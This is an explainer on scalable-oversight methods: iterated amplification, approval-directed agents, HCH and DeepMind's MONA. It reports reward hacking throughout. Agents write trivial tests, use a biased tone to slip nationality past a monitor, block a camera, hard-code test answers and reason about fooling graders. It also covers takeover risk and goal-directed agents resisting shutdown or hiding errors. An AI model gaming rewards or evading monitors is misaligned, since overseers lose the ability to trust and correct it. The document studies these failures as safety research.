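# Iterated amplification and predicted human judgment as ways to train AI systems

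## What to train on when people cannot judge the work

Iterated amplification and training on predicted human judgment are two linked methods for training AI systems on tasks that people cannot check. Every machine learning system needs a training signal, meaning the labels, demonstrations or rewards it learns from. Usually a person can supply one by doing the task or by looking at the result. Nobody can do that reliably for a national economic policy or the defence of a very large computer network, so a developer who wants a system to do such work needs another source for the signal.

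Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at the AI company OpenAI, set out most of the ideas behind both methods. In an interview with Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, he defined alignment (more exactly, intent alignment) as an AI system trying to do what you want. Researchers classify both methods as scalable oversight, the attempt to keep supervision accurate once a system is more capable than its human supervisor.

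### Three sources of a training signal

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by the possible source of their training signal. Some tasks have an algorithmic signal because a program can determine who won a game of Go, for example, or generate examples of correct behaviour. Others have a human signal, which a person provides by labelling a photograph, steering a robot by remote control, or judging the system's attempts so that a program can fit a reward function to those judgments. The remaining tasks are "beyond human scale", because one person can neither perform them nor take in enough of what the system observes to judge its behaviour. The paper gives examples of all three categories for both supervised learning, where a system learns from correct answers, and reinforcement learning, where it learns from rewards.

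| | Algorithmic signal | Human signal | Beyond human scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Image classification | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" uses the example of training an AI system to judge which of two transit system designs is better. A developer could train the system to imitate people's opinions of such designs, but those opinions may be very far from the best answer. Training on how transit systems actually turned out would provide a good signal, but each new data point would take ten years to arrive. A task can therefore be "beyond human scale" partly because feedback is slow. People may well be able to judge an economic policy after several years of growth figures, but a learning system that has to wait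 that long for each correction will not learn much.

In 2018 most machine learning relied on human labels or on rewards scripted by a programmer, and Christiano and colleagues knew of no general method for training on tasks where people cannot judge the work. Whether work can be judged still matters. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten faults in language models, such as deception and sycophancy. They chose these faults partly because public benchmarks can be used to measure whether a fix works. The agents' best training methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Chen and colleagues contrast these faults with problems that are hard to supervise, such as scalable oversight, where people's flawed judgment can lead them to miss an automated researcher's errors.

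### Learning from people, and how a proxy misleads

Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce what a demonstrator did in the same situation. The method is simple and fairly predictable, but the model also copies the demonstrator's mistakes, and nothing in the training signal pushes it to do better than the demonstrator.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to get more reward. This lets it find strategies that nobody demonstrated, but it will also use any strategy it finds that earns reward, including ones the designers would have forbidden if they had thought of them.

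Training from human feedback combines the two sources. People rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and reinforcement learning trains the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues described this as an approach researchers were beginning to explore. It has since become a standard step in building chatbots.

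All of these run into Goodhart's law, which the 2018 paper gives in its usual form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A proxy may track what we care about quite well in ordinary cases, but a system that optimizes hard for the proxy is driven toward unusual cases, including those where the proxy and the real goal diverge.

User satisfaction shows how this happens. Long-term benefit to society is very complicated and nobody can measure it on demand, but anyone can ask users whether they are satisfied. In ordinary use the two go together, since people who got real help tend to say so. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximise reported satisfaction can raise its score by helping more, but Christiano and colleagues point out that it can also do so by keeping up fraudulent appearances or manipulating users into giving high ratings. The training signal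 rewards the same rating equally, however the agent obtained it.

This can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) points out that a system trained on human data might have no notion of truth apart from which answers people call best. If people prefer a plausible wrong answer, training rewards it as if it were correct. The paper's everyday example is a news feed that developers train on clicks and likes because they can count these directly, unlike users' considered preferences.

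The same paper gives several reasons why people's direct answers to questions fall short even when they are honest and trying. Quick answers mostly reflect fast, heuristic thinking and its biases. Some questions require knowledge that people lack. Deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice may require detailed knowledge of both medicine and law, and a harder question might need more specialties than any one person has. Other questions, such as which transit system is best, take more reasoning than a person can do in the time available. The correct answer can also depend on the community, as with how much money a player in a trust game should hand back.

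### Slow judgment and assisted judgment

One response is to train on the verdict a person would reach after long thought, with the relevant facts to hand and someone to point out their biases, instead of their first impression. Philosophers call the end point of such a process reflective equilibrium. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the value of a possible world as how good a person would judge it to be "after an idealized process of reflection". Nobody can collect such verdicts for every case, so a model has to estimate them, ideally from a smaller number of slow judgments that people have actually made. These estimates are predicted judgments, and an agent can also use them to choose its actions. However, the target may not exist. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* says it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for actual humans, whose moral judgments come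 from a messy combination of processes in which reasoning plays a limited part.

Another response is to give the person help instead of more time to think. The person who has to compare the two transit designs can call on several copies of the model being trained. One copy estimates the total cost, another assesses how useful each design would be and to whom, and another looks for risks. The person then weighs the answers, which involves value judgments that no copy was asked to make, such as how to trade costs today against costs in thirty years. This step is called amplification because the person and the copies together should answer better than one copy alone. The next step, distillation, trains a single fast model to reproduce the group's answers. Copies of the new model then replace the old ones and the process repeats, which is why the method is called iterated amplification, or IDA.

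In the distillation step of iterated amplification, a model learns to predict the judgments a person would reach with helpers, including ones the person could not have reached alone. Training such a predictor requires examples of good judgments, which nobody has for tasks beyond human scale. Amplification is a way to produce them. It is slow, because every answer takes a person and many calls to the model, but the trained predictor can then give roughly the same answer in one call. However, a bad prediction in one round becomes bad advice to the person in the next.

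### Why not let people think for longer

Christiano rejects paying people to take their time, the natural remedy for quick verdicts, because he requires any safe method to produce systems about as capable as the unsafe alternative at about the same cost. Otherwise people will be under pressure to use the unsafe one. He told Filan that if delegating to AI is a really efficient way to get things done and nothing else comes close, people may have no good way to opt out, and agreeing to opt out together could be a very hard coordination problem.

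*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) divides competitiveness into two parts. Training competitiveness depends on how much the system costs to train compared with other approaches, and performance competitiveness depends on how good the finished system is. Longer thinking does badly on both.

In the 2018 paper's experiments, ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples to master a handful of toy problems. At one hour each, ten million verdicts would take one person about 5,000 years of full-time work. This is an illustration and not an estimate, because modern language models already know a great deal before any human feedback and can get by with far fewer labels. Still, the labor grows in proportion to the thinking time, and a developer who skips the thinking avoids all of it. The delay matters after training too, because a system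 that waits a day for a considered verdict before each action will lose most contests with one that doesn't wait.

More time does not help with a question that no one person could work out. Christiano gives the example of an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that the people in charge cannot follow. They can approve the design without understanding it or reject it. If they always reject such designs, they avoid the bad ones but give up a large class of things the system could have done for them.

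If both work, predicted judgment solves the first problem and amplification solves the second. I think it is less settled how strictly a method must meet the requirement than Christiano's argument suggests, because the requirement rests on an assumption about how developers behave. If they could agree to go slowly, a safe method that cost three times as much might be good enough. A less competitive system could also be worth having, for instance if it helped people with the research. Christiano told the podcaster Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that AI companies should pause further algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets. Until companies do slow down, the requirement stands more or less as he wrote it.

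### From 2012 to 2026

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "indirect normativity" for the strategy of specifying what is good by describing how one would find out. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make this precise enough to serve as a machine's goal. Roughly, the goal is whatever a simulated human would settle on after deliberating in a hypothetical environment with enormous computing power. The machine would only have to reason about what this process would conclude, not run it, so this line of work involved predicted judgment from the start. Christiano did not consider the proposal an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that it was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

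Critics asked whether a person in such strange surroundings might grow resentful, lose interest in the question, or care less about the real world. The later proposals require much less of the person. In December 2014 Christiano described approval-directed agents, which choose the action that their overseer, the person whose judgment supplies the signal, would rate highest after considering it at length. That could mean a few hours at a desk under normal conditions.

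HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", followed in January 2016. It is an idealised process in which a person answers questions with the help of perfect imitations of themselves, each of which has the same help. ALBA, from the same year, was an early explicit recipe for training a system by this kind of bootstrapping. That November Christiano published "Prosaic AI alignment", which urged researchers to prepare for advanced AI that involves no fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. Ten years later, Morgan S (2026), in *Prosaic AI alignment*, called the essay a foundational text of the increasingly empirical field of AI safety. Christiano's essay also explains why iterated amplification is a recipe for ordinary machine learning. The 2018 paper ran that recipe for the first time, on five toy problems, with a hand-written program in place of the human.

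Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and later worked on evaluating AI models for the US government. In 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, saying that "alignment remains a difficult technical problem".

His public statements late that year were much starker. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reported that he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" before the end of 2029. He put the risk at roughly even odds if development continues as fast as possible. Part of his worry is again Goodhart's law. According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, he is concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create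 confusion to undermine governments*, reported him saying that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants.

According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks better graders should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach, presumably including his own, has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control. He hopes AI systems will work out the solution themselves while progress is at its fastest. People would then have to judge whether the solution was any good, without a benchmark for that sort of alignment research.

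## Agents that act on predicted human approval

Christiano's approval-directed agents use predicted human judgments to choose their actions. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* illustrates this with a human overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

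Write s for the information Arthur has, and R(a) for the rating between 0 and 1 that Hugh would give action a after long consideration. Arthur chooses the action a that maximises

E[ R(a) | s ]

This is the average of the ratings Hugh might give, weighted by how likely Arthur thinks each one is.

Suppose Arthur pays a company's bills. An invoice arrives from a regular supplier, but with new bank details. Arthur thinks there is a 90% chance that the change is genuine, and he expects that Hugh would find out for certain if given a few hours.

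| Action | Hugh's rating if genuine (90%) | Hugh's rating if fraudulent (10%) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay now | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Phone the supplier first | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Delete the invoice | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

Arthur phones the supplier, but this choice depends on how Hugh rates actions. Suppose Hugh gave a 1 to whichever action turned out best and a 0 to the others. Paying would then have an expected rating of 0.90, deleting 0.10 and phoning 0, because phoning is never the best choice in hindsight. Arthur would pay, and one time in ten he would send the money to a thief. Christiano makes the same point with the example of a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing. He suggests that Hugh rate actions by what Arthur could have known at the time, and penalise disasters heavily and excess caution lightly.

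### How this differs from pursuing a goal

A goal-directed agent scores possible outcomes, predicts for itself where each action would lead, and picks the action with the best expected score. In chess, it makes winning moves, whether or not anyone understands why they work. Arthur instead makes the moves he predicts Hugh would think good after studying them, so his decisions can be no better than those of the weaker player of the two.

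The Hugh in the rule is hypothetical, so he can spend hours on a decision that Arthur has to make in a second. He can also have assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight. The decisions he rates can be much smaller, such as which line of play a chess program should examine next. Christiano thinks a system that makes billions of small decisions this way could be much smarter than Hugh.

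An agent that acts on predicted approval and one that pursues a goal also fail differently when they are slightly wrong about what people want. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur becomes a careless agent, and people soon notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal pursues it as competently as it would the right one, and it has a reason to hide the mistake, since being corrected would mean losing that goal. Christiano, writing on Arbital, describes the right behaviour as the centre of a large crater of "good enough" behaviours. Even a vague understanding of people is enough for an agent to predict that they would not approve of being killed and would like to be asked, and an agent that asks will get corrected.

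By Christiano's account, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected that a model of human approval might learn that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, get the details of "utility" wrong, and then predict approval for something irreversible, such as killing the user. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction of what a person would say, and that the real question is how hard it is for a machine to recognise that.

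The researcher Ryan Carey made a different point, which seems harder to answer. Actions close to what people normally do may well be safe even if the model of approval is slightly wrong. But an agent that searches all possible actions for the highest predicted rating does not stay close to such actions, and it may choose one whose predicted rating is too high. Christiano's rule chooses the action with the highest predicted rating, so it carries this risk.

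The third difference is how the agent responds to being shut down. A goal-directed agent that believes it could serve its users better by staying on has a reason to resist. An approval-directed agent switches off if it predicts that its user would rate that action highest. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano allows that the user might make exceptions in extreme cases, but these would depend on what the AI system really knew. He hopes this approach will produce corrigible behaviour, meaning that the agent leaves people able to correct it. He concedes that it leaves the problem to the overseer and doesn't explain how a reasoner could recognise that its own thinking is flawed. The approach also works only if the agent correctly predicts the user's view of shutdown.

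### Imitation and narrow value learning

Christiano groups approval-directed agents with two other designs under the name "act-based agents". All of them work from what the user wants done now and leave decisions about the distant future to the user. An imitation learner takes the action the user would tell it to take. A narrow value learner takes the action the user would prefer, given what the user is trying to get done. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* gives the example of learning that someone is trying to schedule an appointment. An ambitious value learner would learn a person's long-term preferences fully enough that it could keep pursuing them after the person died.

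The three designs can handle the invoice differently. If the company's clerk always pays at once, an imitation learner does the same. An approval-directed agent can phone the supplier even if the clerk never thought of doing so, as long as the clerk would agree on reflection that phoning was better. A narrow value learner might also phone, but it has to infer correctly that the clerk wants bills paid and money kept safe. Approval does better than imitation when people can judge an action that they would not have thought of themselves.

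Christiano says the basic drawback of all act-based agents is that they have only as much foresight as the user. But he thinks it is fine if a person needs a few days to evaluate a decision that the system makes in a few seconds, and the person can use other act-based agents to help. He meant this approach to last only until society is perhaps ten or a hundred times as capable as it is today.

### Learning from a small random sample

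If Hugh never rates anything, Arthur has little to learn from. If Hugh rates everything, Arthur saves him no work.

The post *Human in the counterfactual loop* proposes that whenever a system needs human feedback, it flips a biased coin with a small probability of heads, say 0.001%. If the coin comes up heads, a person receives the relevant context and gives feedback. Either way, the system predicts what the person would say on heads and acts on that prediction. The person's actual feedback then becomes training data for the next prediction. Since the system doesn't wait for the feedback before acting, the person can take a week to give it, and it could even come from a whole electorate.

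If an agent makes 100,000 decisions a year and each has a 1% chance of being rated by a person, it gets about 1,000 ratings. At two hours each, these take 2,000 hours, roughly one full-time job. Rating every decision with the same care would take about 100 people. At a 0.001% chance, the agent would get about one rating a year, so a rate that low only makes sense for a system that makes far more decisions.

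The sample has to be random so that the rated decisions resemble the unrated ones. Then a model that predicts well on the rated decisions should predict about equally well on the unrated ones, provided the agent can't tell in advance which decisions someone will rate. The 1,000 ratings also measure the model's accuracy. If its predictions are badly wrong on 50 of them, they are probably badly wrong on 5% of all decisions, give or take about one percentage point.

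A 1% sample is likely to miss rare disasters. Suppose the agent makes a catastrophic mistake in one decision out of 10,000, or ten times a year. The chance that the sample misses all ten is 0.99 to the tenth power, about 90%. Christiano's original post suggests a partial remedy for high-stakes settings, where Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him directly, even when Arthur has already predicted the answer correctly. Arthur will then also ask when he only thinks he knows the answer.

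### What "considered at length" has to mean

Critics argue that approval direction only hides two problems that goal-directed designs also face. In their view, the first lies in the definition of approval, because developers must either specify who the user is and what counts as reflection or train a system to learn both, and neither is easy. The second lies in the agent's internal workings, because a machine that is good at finding highly rated actions may have goals of its own.

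Christiano agrees that both problems remain, but he thinks the first is much smaller for approval. A person judging an action needs to know only what the AI system knows, whereas judging a whole possible future, which may span billions of years, would require becoming far wiser than anyone is now. He gives the example of an agent choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer only needs to work out which box is more likely to contain it, given the agent's evidence and the time the agent has to think.

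This is why a few hours at a desk might be enough. People can also carry out such a process and use the results as training data, which they could not do with centuries of imagined reflection. The drawback is that the reflection has to stay short. Christiano mentions interactions of about a week between people and existing AI systems, and calls it a big open question whether that would leave the person well enough informed. HCH, the idealised person who consults perfect imitations of themselves, is a later attempt to define the result of much longer consideration.

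His first answer on internal goals is to apply the rule inside the agent as well. Arthur would carry out a calculation because Hugh would approve of that calculation, not because it helps Arthur find a highly rated action. Such an agent would not look for errors in Hugh's ratings, since Hugh would disapprove of the search. His second answer is that even a crude internal goal would do little harm, because it operates only within the choice of a single action and the overseer would give a bad action a low rating.

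Christiano called this probably the most important question for follow-up work. In the original post he doubted that a search that treats candidate agents as black boxes and scores only their behaviour could produce an approval-directed agent. He later withdrew that conclusion. Modern training is much closer to such a search than to his first answer, a design in which an overseer approves each internal step, and developers do not yet know how to build that design. The two-box argument is stronger. It shows that the target is much closer than a verdict on the whole future, though the overseer still has to learn what the agent knows.

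### MONA, a version for reinforcement learning

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a training method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and tested it. One of them, David Lindner, told Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, that Christiano's post on approval-directed agents already contained many of the relevant ideas. The method targets a form of reward hacking in which an agent takes several steps to get a high reward in a way its designers would not want, such as disabling a sensor now to collect undeserved reward later.

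Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action that maximises

r(now) + expected rewards from all later steps

The second term is what makes the agent plan ahead. It also rewards the first step of a hack for what the hack eventually earns. MONA drops that term and puts an overseer's judgment in its place:

r(now) + approval(now)

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much an action improves later prospects, made without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if their steps look promising to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove, for an idealised diagram of the two setups, that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate state, reward and approval. A MONA agent can therefore still gain by misleading the person who approves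 the current step.

The researchers tested MONA in three small environments designed so that an agent could earn reward by cheating. In the first, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and was rewarded when the code passed those tests. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked for code to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned less reward in training, but its code did better on separate, good-quality tests.

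In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A right answer scored 1 point and a wrong one minus 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher, though its summaries almost never set off a monitor looking for nationality. It had learned to describe English applicants in a more negative tone than Welsh ones. When the researchers swapped the nationality and left the rest of the application unchanged, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while MONA's stayed the same.

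The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a simple grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can score twice. In the team's released data, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning ended up cheating 91.5% of the time. Agents trained with MONA cheated 0.0% of the time and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. When the researchers started MONA training from an agent that always cheated, the agent unlearned the cheat.

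These experiments show that the mechanism can work, but the results depended partly on details of the setup. Filan asked why the agent trained with MONA did not also write trivial tests, since trivial tests can be correct. Lindner thought the main reason was probably that the language model grading the tests also gave higher scores to more thorough ones, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. He considers this a fair stand-in for a human grader, who would find ten identical tests odd. The team did not try a grader that rewarded correctness alone.

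### Where approval lets the hack back in

The protection depends on where the approval comes from. In one version of the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model finish the job and used the copy's score as the approval. The cheating came back because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the copy. A prediction market could fail in a similar way, because traders might spot the hidden nationality signal and correctly forecast a high reward without saying how the agent would get it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore prefer an overseer who predicts how useful an action will be without ever looking at real or simulated results.

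Even a person's own forecast can allow some of this. Filan raised with Lindner an argument that Richard Ngo made in 2020. Suppose an AI system is writing a book, and the overseer approves the first paragraph because they foresee that the book will sell well, but not that it will sell well as propaganda. The overseer has then rewarded the first step of a bad plan. Lindner accepted that an agent with such a plan could do as well as possible under MONA. He thinks training is unlikely to find that kind of agent, because the overseer would have to predict the good result and miss the bad route to it. He may well be right for most tasks, but this is a judgment about likelihood, and according to the paper, MONA gives no guarantee against multi-step hacks.

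MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit in a single step, such as flattering the user, so developers have to keep steps short enough to check. Lindner suggests, for example, letting an agent work for an hour and then judging its approach, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the result, as ordinary training might. Collecting that approval probably costs more money than MONA's simpler training saves.

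The method also gives up some performance. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 and which top players first took for a blunder. MONA would probably never learn such a move, because the overseer would not see its value in advance. MONA can still beat imitation. If the approval for each action equals the long-run value that an expert would get by taking over after it, and training works perfectly, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every position. Nobody has measured how much better than the expert it can do in practice. Filan suggested training a Go program on the judgment of a good amateur to see how far it would surpass the amateur.

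In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought that the systems of the time probably did not need MONA, because developers could still detect reward hacking and patch it. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that modern agents often cheat, for instance by hard-coding answers to automated tests, and that they sometimes reason openly about fooling the grader. Patching has clearly not kept up, though these cases do not refute the 2025 advice, since researchers caught them.

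The Camera Dropbox result used perfect approval, calculated from an agent that already did the task properly. A real overseer's approval would come from a model trained on limited data, as in Christiano's rule. Heath (2026) tried that in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. He trained one simple classifier to predict whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it belonged to the cheat, and used the difference between their outputs as approval. His best agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

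It is hard to say what this means for MONA, because Heath trained that agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most settings only once. As he points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has no opportunity to cheat. With more training, it might learn to do the task or to block the camera.

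## HCH, a model of what a person would conclude with unlimited help

HCH is Christiano's attempt to define what an overseer would say after thinking for much longer than a few hours, without having to describe what a person would be like after centuries of thought.

*Humans Consulting HCH*, which Christiano posted in January 2016 and again in 2018, describes a person named Hugh who has a machine that answers questions. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end.

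### Building HCH level by level

At level 0, a person named Hugh answers a question alone in, say, an hour. At level 1, he has the same hour but can question perfect imitations of his level 0 self. At level 2, the imitations he consults are at level 1, so they can consult level 0 imitations of their own. HCH is what this process approaches as the number of levels grows without limit.

Nobody can imitate Hugh perfectly, so Christiano also defines a version for a real prediction algorithm P. This version, HCHᴾ, is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. Rafael Harth, commenting on the post, turned the circular definition into a series of steps, which amount to this:

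HCHᴾ(0) = P's prediction of Hugh's answer when he works alone

HCHᴾ(n) = P's prediction of Hugh's answer when he can consult HCHᴾ(n − 1)

Harth describes each level more briefly as P's learned prediction of the level below, but the definition has to include Hugh. If P only predicted its own earlier output, no level would improve on the one before.

HCHᴾ differs from P's prediction of HCH. Christiano expects that asking P directly what the whole tree of copies would conclude would give better answers, but HCHᴾ is easier to build because Hugh can answer questions with access to HCHᴾ(n − 1), which gives P real examples to learn from. Nobody can get an answer from HCH itself. Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, an earlier wording of the same post, makes this point about a system trained to maximise the score that HCH would give its actions. Such a system would probably act better than the buildable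 version, but no one can supply the scores.

The definition doesn't guarantee that Hugh gets a useful answer. If he passes every question on unchanged, so does every copy of him, and nobody ever answers it. The process does end if he answers easy questions himself and splits hard ones into easier ones, because the questions eventually become easy enough for a copy to answer directly.

Another commenter asked whether HCH might have several possible answers, some of them strange. If Hugh always passes a certain question to the machine and repeats its answer, then both "yes" and "no" fit the definition. Christiano agreed that HCH is not uniquely defined when the chain of questions never ends. He would not count on a training method to find a good solution by itself, and thought someone would have to rule out the bad ones.

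### One question through two levels

Suppose Hugh wants to know whether to have laser eye surgery. He is 30, has dry eyes, and spends $200 a year on contact lenses. The operation costs $3,000. He asks two copies of himself, A and B, and each of them asks one more copy, who works without help.

| Who | What he sees | What he returns |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A1 | At what age do people who have had laser eye surgery usually need glasses again? | About 45, for reading. |
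| Copy A | I am 30. Laser eye surgery costs $3,000 and would save me $200 a year on lenses. Is it worth it financially? | It about breaks even. You would save for roughly 15 years. |
| Copy B1 | How does laser eye surgery affect dryness of the eyes? | It often makes eyes drier for some months, and occasionally for good. |
| Copy B | I have dry eyes. Is laser eye surgery a bad idea for me? | It is riskier for you than for most people. Have your eyes tested first. |
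| Hugh | Should I have laser eye surgery? | Not yet. The money is about even, so it depends on the test. |

A also sees A1's answer before he replies, and B sees B1's. Hugh sees the answers from A and B, but nothing that A1 or B1 wrote. A1 doesn't know that money is at stake, and B doesn't know what the operation costs. Hugh still has to decide that a risk to his eyes matters more than the convenience of going without lenses, though he could have asked a copy to think about that too.

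### What copies may pass to one another

The example shows weak HCH, in which a copy receives a question, returns an answer and disappears. If Hugh wants to ask B how reliable the test is, he has to ask a new copy and repeat whatever it needs to know.

In strong HCH, Hugh can go back to the same B, who remembers their exchange, and he can put A in touch with B. Copies can also hand each other pointers, which are references to material that the receiver can open or pass on without reading. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by Ought, a research group that studied ways of dividing up thinking, gives the example of sorting a list with a million entries. No copy could read the list in fifteen minutes, so nobody could state the problem in weak HCH. With pointers, each copy can look at a few entries and pass on references to the rest.

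According to Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, most people took "HCH" to mean the weak version, but Christiano was by then using it for the strong one.

Strong HCH may lose part of HCH's appeal. If Hugh can keep returning to one copy, that copy can think for a very long time, and the work no longer has to consist of short pieces that someone can check separately. A real version would replace the copy with a trained model. Once that model was more capable than Hugh, he might do best to give it the whole question and keep asking it to continue, leaving him little to oversee.

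### How hard a problem the copies could solve

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the question. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei used it to analyse debate, a training method in which two models argue before a human judge. They replaced the human with a program that can solve any problem in P, the problems a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They asked which problems the method would answer correctly if both models argued perfectly.

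Hubinger applied the same test to iterated amplification in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). A method reaches a complexity class if the human has some strategy that would make a perfectly trained model solve every problem in the class. Hubinger showed that weak HCH reaches at least PSPACE, and soon raised this lower bound to EXP in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020).

| Class | What a computer needs to solve its problems | Method that reaches it |
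|---|---|---|
| P | Time that grows as a power of the question's length | Imitating a person |
| PSPACE | Memory that grows as a power of the question's length | Debate |
| EXP | Time that grows exponentially | Amplification with weak HCH |
| R | Any finite amount of time and memory | Amplification with strong HCH |

In all of Hubinger's proofs, copies of Hugh simulate a computer program. In the first proof for weak HCH, each copy carries out one step and writes out the computer's entire memory for the next copy. The proof reaches only PSPACE because that memory has to be short enough for a copy to read.

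In the improved proof, each question is only about what one memory location held at one step. To answer it, a copy asks other copies for a few such facts about the previous step. The questions stay short even for very long runs, because a step number around 2^100 has only 31 digits. But if no copy reuses an answer, simulating just 100 steps takes more than 10^30 copies.

Strong HCH removes the limit on memory. To run a program, the copies store its memory as a chain of pointers. Each copy opens only the place where the program is working, carries out one step and passes the chain on. The copies can therefore solve any problem that some program is certain to solve eventually.

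A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* thought these results might be bad news. If we can't build machines that solve problems outside P, then we can't build the perfectly trained models in the proofs, and arguments that those models would be safe don't apply to the ones we can build. (This assumes that PSPACE is larger than P, which nearly everyone believes.) Another commenter replied that the classes are only an analogy. A person can solve a small logic puzzle of a kind that most researchers believe lies outside P, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, although multiplication is in P. Knowing that a method would work under perfect conditions is still useful, much as a proof of convergence gives some confidence in a learning algorithm.

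I find the reply convincing about the purpose of the proofs, but it doesn't address the worry about safety. The proofs compare how far different methods could in principle extend a person's abilities, which depends heavily on the rules for passing information. They don't show how a slightly imperfect model would behave.

Human judgment raises a further difficulty for this kind of proof. A program can consult a person's view on a matter of taste but can't compute it, so a useful result should still hold when everyone involved can consult a black box of this kind. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) notes that IP = PSPACE, a theorem about how much a weak verifier can learn by questioning a powerful prover, does not always hold in that setting. The paper avoids the problem by considering only computations that are robust in a certain sense. Hubinger's proofs for HCH don't use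 that theorem. The copies carry out the steps, and any copy can answer a question about Hugh's taste, as long as the question is short enough to read.

### A target that training can only approach

Running HCH would take an endless supply of perfect copies of one person. Harth points out that time would also have to freeze for each copy until the copies below had answered, since otherwise Hugh's hour would run out before anyone deep in the tree had started. Ought looked for ways to run HCH with real people. Its preferred method stops the clock at each question and gives the next stretch of work to a different person, who has only the written notes. Each question also has a budget that limits how many more questions it can lead to.

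Training does not remove the limits, because each level of HCHᴾ needs another round of training and errors in P's predictions enter at every level. The full version would need infinitely many rounds. Hubinger describes HCH as the fixed point of iterated amplification, where another round would change nothing, when each new model learns to imitate the person and the helpers. Zhu warns against picturing the trained model as a tree of little humans, because it may reach the same answers as HCH in quite different ways.

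Christiano wrote that HCH was the best way he knew at the time to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely. In the earlier version on Arbital, he also called it "a pretty problematic model", though one with few competitors. Its advantage is that it can be stated exactly. Once someone has chosen the person, how much time each copy gets and what copies can pass to one another, HCH has a definite answer, provided the copies eventually stop asking further questions. What Hugh would think after 10,000 years, however, depends on how he stayed alive and sane, whom he talked to, and much else that nobody has specified.

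Such a definition makes HCH right by its own standard, whatever mistakes Hugh makes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) finds the same assumption in formal analyses of debate, which treat the human's judgments as defining what is correct. The paper instead allows the human to make mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the human carries out a check wrongly, and users of the method must supply limits on both rates.

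### Whether its verdict would be a good one

Each person in HCH thinks only briefly, however much thinking the copies do in total. Critics compare it to an endless bureaucracy, where people who each have an hour to work read memos from others with the same limit. Someone who studies a subject for years develops an intuition for it that they may not be able to convey in a memo.

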